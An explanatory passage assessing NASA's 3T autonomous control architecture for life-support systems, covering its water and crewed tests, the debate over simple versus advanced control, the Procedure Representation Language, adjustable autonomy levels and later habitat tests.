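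Neither the water system test nor the 1997 crewed test shows that people could safely rely on 3T with nobody outside to help. No crew depended on the water system, and its failures resulted in lost bacteria, ruined membranes and delay. In the 1997 test, 3T managed only one person's share of the oxygen, and the control room was staffed day and night.

The developers reported on their own work and served as the duty engineers in the water test. Because they had written the procedures, they could probably check the system faster than an ordinary operator, so their workload may understate what other users would face. In their favour, they published embarrassing failures in detail, including the air forced into the filter beds.

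### The case for simple control

In *Minimum Control Requirements for Advanced Life Support Systems* (2003), Richard Boulanger and Harry Jones challenged the need for systems like 3T. According to Jones's summary in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support* (2019), they argued that simple, reliable low-level methods can control life support adequately, and that advanced methods add complexity without clearly making it more reliable.

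A common low-level method is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which many factories use. It works from the error *e*, the difference between the setpoint and the reading:

correction = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt)

A PID controller could probably have kept the gas-liquid separator half full by adjusting the feed pump. Its proportional term responds to the present error, its integral term to accumulated error, and its derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the controller by choosing a constant for each term.

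Bonasso and colleagues partly agree. They found the individual subsystems, except possibly the biological processor, relatively straightforward to control. Each needed one procedure to start and another to stop or stand by, some pump and valve checks, and automatic shutdowns. They argue that the difficulty comes from connecting subsystems, which expanded the condensate pump's procedure from two methods to seven. But seven methods are still a manageable set of rules, and a conventional industrial controller might have handled them.

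The argument about reliability rests on the number of parts that have to work at the same time. If they fail independently, the chance that the whole system is working is:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

A system with ten parts that each work 99.9% of the time works about 99% of the time, and one with twenty such parts works about 98% of the time. The network failures in the water test were an example of this problem. The remedy was a simple timer in the lowest tier, the kind of control Boulanger and Jones favoured.

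Extra parts can also prevent failures. The sequencer helped staff restart the equipment after a stoppage, and the tube-clearing scheduler kept the biological processor going. The added complexity is worthwhile if it prevents more downtime than it causes, but the developers published no figures showing whether it did. Boulanger and Jones were therefore right that nobody had shown an improvement in reliability, though it was also untested whether their simpler approach would have run this equipment as well.

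With conventional software, someone had sat at a console for 16 hours a day, partly out of habit and caution. The water team kept people in the laboratory even when 3T was running the system, until the team had reason to trust the controls. Staff might have come to trust conventional controllers as much, given good alarms and remote displays.

The effort of developing software also counts against a complex design. In *Control System Architectures, Technologies, and Concepts*, Boulanger and Overland (2004) cite estimates by Honeywell and Boeing that software takes 60% to 80% of the effort of developing a complex control system. In the earlier *Evaluation of Fieldbus and Software Component Technologies*, Boulanger, Overland and Jones (2001) connected an existing life-support system to a fieldbus, a digital network that links industrial instruments to their controllers, and set up measures of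 integration cost, programming effort and reliability. Similar measurements for 3T would have made a comparison possible even without a second water system.

### How far the tests tried the planner

The case for 3T's full design is strongest for decisions that affect later supplies, which the planner handles. It did so in 1997, but for only 75 days. With a burn every four days, it would have scheduled at most 19 incinerations, along with three to five rounds of harvesting and replanting. Many of these events followed the same pattern.

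A planner is most valuable when a plan fails and it has to find another. The developers had demonstrated replanning with a simulated robot, but in their accounts of the 1997 test they do not report how often the planner had to replan or how well the new plans worked. The test is good evidence that the planner could run alongside real equipment for weeks, but much weaker evidence that a planner was needed.

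The water test added little evidence. Bonasso and colleagues write that the test let them prove the usefulness of the entire architecture, but routine operation did not need the planner, and the top tier's main contribution was the tube-clearing scheduler.

The water team's request for this scheduler showed that the staff wanted to stop coming in at night. The developers believed it also showed a need for artificial intelligence. However, a short conventional program could have ranked the tubes, and Jones's summary includes scheduling methods among the simple techniques that Boulanger and Jones considered sufficient.

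### The cost of recoding

Kortenkamp and colleagues conceded in 2001 that the system required expensive recoding. This was because people had written the procedures, the planner's task descriptions and the knowledge of the equipment by hand, so handling a situation that none of these covered required both a programmer and someone who understood the hardware.

Installing new procedures without stopping the equipment saved time, but someone still had to write them. The Houston team could do this because its programmers were available throughout the test. A crew on Mars would have to wait for new code from Earth or write it themselves.

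Kortenkamp and colleagues proposed machine learning as a remedy and tried it in a simplified simulation of a habitat. Every simulated hour, a program divided energy among air, water and food production. The mission ended if, for instance, the crew had too little clean air for more than three hours. The researchers compared reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and reward, with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the best strategies found so far. A genetic algorithm that worked in several steps did much better than the standard versions of either method.

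This is weak evidence about real equipment. The simulation had no random events and did not track mass, so the amounts of material going in and out did not have to balance. Jones describes a later learning program, by Klein and colleagues in 2004, that outperformed an expert's controller partly by exploiting non-linear behaviour in the simulation. Such a strategy may fail if the real equipment behaves differently.

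Learning also creates a safety problem, because a program must try new actions to improve. Kortenkamp and colleagues said that a system with people inside must learn within guaranteed safety margins, and that engineers must be able to inspect what it has learned. Experts would still have to define those margins and check the results, so learning would change their work without eliminating it.

### Procedures compared with models

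Biswas and colleagues compared 3T's hand-written procedures with controllers that use a mathematical model of the equipment. The group included Bonasso and Kortenkamp, who had worked on 3T, and researchers at Vanderbilt University who had developed the model-based system.

At each step, a model-based controller predicts what would happen over a short period if it took each of several possible actions. It gives each predicted state a score:

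score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

Each *P* is a measure of performance, and its weight *w* lies between −1 and 1. For example, water production might have a positive weight and power use a negative one. The controller takes the first action on the path with the best score, reads the sensors and repeats the calculation. Higher-level controllers manage the stores between subsystems, and one at the top makes sure supplies last for the whole mission.

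The Vanderbilt group tried this in a simulation of four people spending 90 days in a lunar habitat. Stored drinking water fell from 650 litres to 150, and the waste-water tank never held more than 25 litres. The crew had enough water for the mission, but at the same average rate, the remaining water would have lasted only another 27 days.

3T had run real hardware with clogged tubes and failing sensors, while the model-based controllers had run only a simulation. Comparing them is therefore more useful for showing what each approach lacked than for deciding which was better. Biswas and colleagues concluded that 3T lacked the models of changing conditions it needed to use scarce resources efficiently and move smoothly between control states. The model-based system had no procedures for specialised work such as recovering from faults, and no meaningful way for users to interact with it.

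A proposal for combining the two included an example with an invented fault in the carbon dioxide removal equipment. At first, the model-based controllers compensate by adjusting heaters, blowers and pumps. When the fault gets worse, 3T's planner schedules a two-day repair and postpones a spacewalk. The commander explains that the spacewalk depends on the positions of the Moon and Earth and cannot be rescheduled. The planner then delays the repair and cancels the crew's exercise so that they produce less carbon dioxide.

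The commander's role matters because neither the models nor the procedures included that constraint. A combined system could use resources better but make the recoding problem worse, because people would have to maintain both the models and the procedures.

### Conventional controllers on the space station

Jones found in 2019 that life support on the International Space Station still used conventional low-level controllers for its individual processors. NASA had expected the station to have supervisory control, in which a central computer adjusts the setpoints of the separate controllers, but found this infeasible during design in the early 1990s. A 2004 specification for the station's water recovery system required automatic fault detection, isolation and recovery, but NASA dropped the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement.

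NASA made the original decision before the Houston tests, so it cannot have been a judgment of 3T. The change in 2006 is more informative, because the developers had published their results from the water test by then, but the reasons Jones gives have little to do with how well 3T performed. The station had the only operational system of its kind, so unlike car makers, its engineers had no series of models to improve. NASA also considered reliable equipment and more complete recycling more urgent than advanced control.

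Jones accepts that automated planning and scheduling saved operators' time in the test beds, but considers it unclear whether the research as a whole was worth its cost. This assessment does not independently confirm the test results, because Jones takes the sixteen-month figure from Bonasso and colleagues. It also does not independently support the 2003 argument, which Jones helped to write.

Conventional controllers can support a crew on the station, but Jones reports high failure rates, difficult maintenance and considerable human effort even in normal operation. The need for better control also depends on storage. A large volume of air or water absorbs short-term imbalances, which gives simple controllers time to correct them. Jones expects life support with smaller stores and more complete recycling to need more capable control. For a distant mission, designers would have to weigh the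 mass of extra storage against the risks of more complex software.

Freed and colleagues add that mission managers usually reject such software as too risky. Even Remote Agent, which its designers intended to control a spacecraft for a whole mission, got only partial control for two weeks at a non-critical time. Freed and colleagues think the best way to build trust is a long history of use, preferably in different applications and with many different users. The water test gave 3T a long period of use, but with only one group of users in one laboratory.

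## Reusing the method on new hardware and written procedures

After the water test, the developers rebuilt 3T to run a new distiller and used its middle tier to carry out written procedures like those that astronauts and flight controllers already follow.

### The cascade distiller

The distiller recovered water by evaporating it under vacuum in a spinning machine. The spin separated vapour from liquid and moved the water through the machine, so the design could work in microgravity. Honeywell and the Thermodistillation Company of Kyiv developed it with Johnson's Crew and Thermal Systems Division. *Cascade Distillation Subsystem Development Testing* (Callahan, Lubman and colleagues, 2008) gives its targets as up to 5 kilograms of water an hour, using less than about 290 watt-hours per kilogram.

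The control engineers replaced their large computer racks with small built-in controllers and spares for this machine. Bonasso and colleagues write that the team could divide the software among the controllers in many ways and rearrange the equipment or the controls with little downtime. The team also replaced the message passing that had let one bad packet bring down every program in the water test. The new version used CORBA, a standard that lets programs on different computers call one another's functions.

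The papers give different lengths for the test. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost (2007), in *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures*, expected tests in the spring and summer of 2007. A paper that Bonasso and colleagues published that July gives 18 months, which was probably the planned length, since a test begun in the spring could have run for only a few months by then. Bonasso (2008), in *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing*, calls the test year-long. That fits *Cascade Distillation Subsystem Development*, in which Callahan, Lubman and Pickering (2009) report that the first round of testing ended in fiscal year 2008, which closed in September 2008.

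According to Bonasso, 3T ran the distiller autonomously and continuously, and people could take over all or part of it. The abstract gives no running hours or number of interventions to compare with the water test's 98.75%. The claim that the new design greatly reduced downtime comes from the July 2007 paper, so it can be based on at most a few months' experience with the distiller. The distiller test is better evidence that 3T could move to new hardware than that it had become more reliable.

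Between May and August 2009, engineers fed the distiller about 1,500 kilograms of waste water in two mixtures, each meant to match what four people produce in 30 days. Callahan, Patel and Pickering (2010) report that it recovered 93.4% of a mixture of urine and humidity condensate, and 90.3% when the mixture also contained wash water. It used less than 120 watt-hours per kilogram, under half the limit.

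These are good results for a distiller but weak evidence about 3T. The abstract does not name the control software, and at 5 kilograms an hour the machine could have produced all that water in under 12 days of running. Callahan, Pensinger and Sargusingh write in *Cascade Distiller System Performance Testing Interim Results* that an improved distiller later ran with a control system "developed by Johnson Space Center", which may or may not have been 3T.

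### Procedures that a computer can follow

NASA had tens of thousands of procedures for the space shuttle and the space station. In *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost explain that procedure writers used a word processor. NASA converted the station's procedures to XML, a format for labelling text, but the labels only controlled how the page looked. A computer could display an instruction to close a switch, but the file did not specify which command would close it.

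Following the station's written procedures by hand was slow. The procedure for activating the air revitalization system was 19 pages long, and in its first step the reader had to go through several screens to reach one power switch. Ground controllers sent thousands of commands a year to the station's life-support equipment.

The team's Procedure Representation Language (PRL) kept the readable text and added the exact commands, the readings that confirm them and the conditions for going on:

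| Condition | When the software checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Before the procedure begins | The procedure waits until it is true |
| Precondition | Once the start condition is true | If false, the procedure fails at once |
| Invariant | Throughout | If it becomes false, the procedure fails |
| End | Throughout | When true, the procedure is finished |
| Postcondition | After the procedure finishes | If false, the procedure has failed |

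A PRL procedure closely resembles a RAP, with parts that do similar jobs to the RAP's context clause and success test. In the station tests, a translator turned PRL into RAP code, and the RAP interpreter from 3T's middle tier ran it. The procedures did not depend on that interpreter. The team also translated them into PLEXIL, a NASA language for automated plans, and commanded a humanoid robot called Centaur with a new program that read PRL directly.

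Procedures could be reused as well as the interpreter. Kortenkamp and colleagues describe a calibration procedure written for smoke detectors in general, and the operator chooses the detector when the procedure runs. Writers could build such procedures in an editor called PRIDE by dragging commands and readings into place.

PRIDE partly addressed the complaint that 3T needed expensive recoding, because people who knew the equipment could write procedures even if they weren't programmers. But they still had to supply the conditions. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that existing station procedures often left out those conditions because flight controllers and crews learned them in training.

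### Who sets the level of autonomy

The 2008 version had three levels, which the team chose after interviewing flight controllers:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Manual | The software prompts a person, who does the work on separate displays and confirms when it is done |
| Consent | The software asks permission and then acts. If the person refuses, the procedure stops |
| Automated | The software checks the conditions, sends the commands and checks the readings |

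The procedure's author first specifies whether each instruction can be carried out only by people, only by software or by either. If either is allowed, the procedure must contain both a manual and an automatic method. Within those limits, the operator then uses the procedure display to choose a level of automation for the whole procedure, a step or a single instruction. An instruction without its own setting uses its step's setting, and a step without one uses the procedure's.

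The writer of a procedure can let software perform a step only if the step has an electronic command, and the software can confirm the result only if a sensor measures it. Flight rules, which are NASA's rules for operating a mission, may also require a person's approval or leave a decision to people. One flight rule forbids firing the station's thrusters during a spacewalk. In 2006 these rules existed only as ordinary text, so software could not check a procedure against them, and the writer had to know which ones applied.

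Including both methods from the start allowed NASA to certify a procedure once and let operators automate more of it later. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe choosing the levels of automation before a procedure starts. This was less flexible than the 1997 gas transfer software, which let engineers take over a task while it was running.

### One procedure under two settings

A short procedure for the cascade distiller fills its cold loop with de-ionized water, which contains almost no dissolved salts. Its precondition is that the distiller is spinning at 1,200 revolutions a minute, and it has 60 seconds to finish. Kortenkamp and colleagues describe what happens when an operator sets its only step to manual. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical alternative, in which the operator automates the step but asks for consent before the water valve opens:

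| Action | Step set to manual | Step automated, with consent for the water valve |
|---|---|---|
| Check the distiller's speed | Software | Software |
| Apply vacuum | Person | Software |
| Open the valve to the product tank | Person | Software |
| Open the water valve | Person | Software, once a person agrees |
| Wait until the loop is full | Person | Software |
| Close the water valve | Person | Software |

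The software does the speed check in both cases, so a hurried operator cannot skip it. If the operator refuses consent in the second case, the procedure stops with the vacuum applied and the product valve already open. Someone then has to decide whether to leave the equipment in that state.

The one-minute time limit may also be plenty for software but too short for a person, who has to do all the work in the same minute, and a request for consent could go unanswered for longer than a minute. In the published example, if time runs out while the loop is filling, the procedure fails before it reaches the instruction to close the water valve, so another procedure or a person has to turn off the water. The example is simplified, and the real procedure may have dealt with this.

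Schreckenghost and colleagues tested the levels on a detailed simulation of the space station. They made a power switch trip, which cut power to everything it supplied, and ran the 16-step procedure for diagnosing the fault. A person did every step in the first run, and the software did eight of them in the second. Both runs worked, and the second seemed faster because nobody had to find the right screen before checking a reading. The team called this evidence anecdotal and gave no times, so the experiment is better evidence that one procedure can work at different levels than that automating steps saves time.

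### Simulated and planned habitats

Some of this work had begun in the Adjustable Autonomy Testbed, which connected 3T to a simulated air system. *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed* (Malin and Schreckenghost, 2001) describes electronic procedures that listed the conditions before each step and its expected effects. The testbed also used Livingstone, a NASA program that infers the state of equipment from a model. If 3T had turned on a heat exchanger but the air passing through it did not cool, Livingstone inferred that the exchanger was off.

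In one demonstration, the air blower stopped and 3T turned it back on. In another, the heat exchanger stopped and 3T asked a person to restart it. The demonstrations covered only simulated faults.

The developers also planned to use 3T in BIO-Plex, a complex for testing life support based on living organisms. *An Integrated Approach to BIO-Plex Control Systems Design* (1998) proposes a three-layer system built mostly from commercial products. The middle layer distributes data over the network, unlike 3T's middle tier, which chooses procedures. In 2001, Boulanger and colleagues were still estimating how complex and expensive the control system would be.

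The plan to use 3T in BIO-Plex seems to have gone no further. TRACLabs' company profile *Pete Bonasso* lists his work with 3T on plant nutrients, air revitalization, gas exchange and water recovery, but does not mention BIO-Plex.

By 2008 the team was trying its procedures in a new testbed for a lunar habitat. *Adjustable Automation for Lunar Habitat Control* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 2008) describes simulations of life support, crew, spacewalks and power, along with some physical hardware. Bonasso's later prototype, CASE, ran in simulation in 2018, so it added no experience with real pumps and microbes.

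TRACLabs' *Habitat Automation* describes four two-week missions in HERA, a NASA habitat where crews of four lived and worked as if they were flying to an asteroid and back. The crews used PRIDE to control carbon dioxide removal, temperature and power. Partly automating a procedure freed time for other tasks and reduced errors, which were already rare.

The 1997 test could not provide this evidence because engineers outside the habitat operated the gas transfer software. However, the HERA crews controlled simulated equipment, so their air did not depend on it. TRACLabs, which sells PRIDE, carried out the study with San Jose State University.

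### Use in flight and in current tests

There is no clear evidence from 2025 or 2026 that 3T runs on a spacecraft or in a NASA habitat test. PRIDE has the best-documented connection to space missions, mostly as a tool for writing procedures. NASA Spinoff's *Procedure-Authoring Tool Improves Safety on Oil Rigs* (2013) reports that NASA used PRIDE for the station's medical procedures in 2008 and for the experimental Morpheus lander in 2012. NASA also used it to write procedures for a prototype display for Orion, a spacecraft designed to carry astronauts beyond Earth orbit.

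An astronaut may read such a procedure on a screen and do every step by hand, so these uses do not establish that PRIDE controlled equipment in flight, much less that 3T did. A NASA project record describes PRIDE as in current use, but the record is undated, so it does not show whether PRIDE is still in use in 2026.

Newer habitat software does some of the same jobs as 3T but isn't clearly descended from it. *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, by Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, describes a 2018 test at Johnson of a simulated habitat with nobody aboard. When a fault reduced the available power, the software made a new schedule and turned off less important equipment. It handled eight scenarios, some with faults.

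At least two people link that test to the 3T developers. Jeremy Frank had sponsored their work on adjustable procedures, and Tam Ngo had helped with the Centaur robot. The test's software used core Flight System, a framework NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center first developed for spacecraft. Shared colleagues and a similar division of work are not enough to show that the software used any of 3T's code or design.

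Such software is still needed. In 2025, Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues introduced *HabSim-HMS*, the part of a lunar habitat simulator that diagnoses faults and schedules repairs. They write that finding and managing faults on the space station still relies heavily on ground control, and that existing software for this work is typically proprietary, so researchers working on distant habitats cannot use it. HabSim-HMS is open-source and has its own architecture, which does not appear to derive from 3T.
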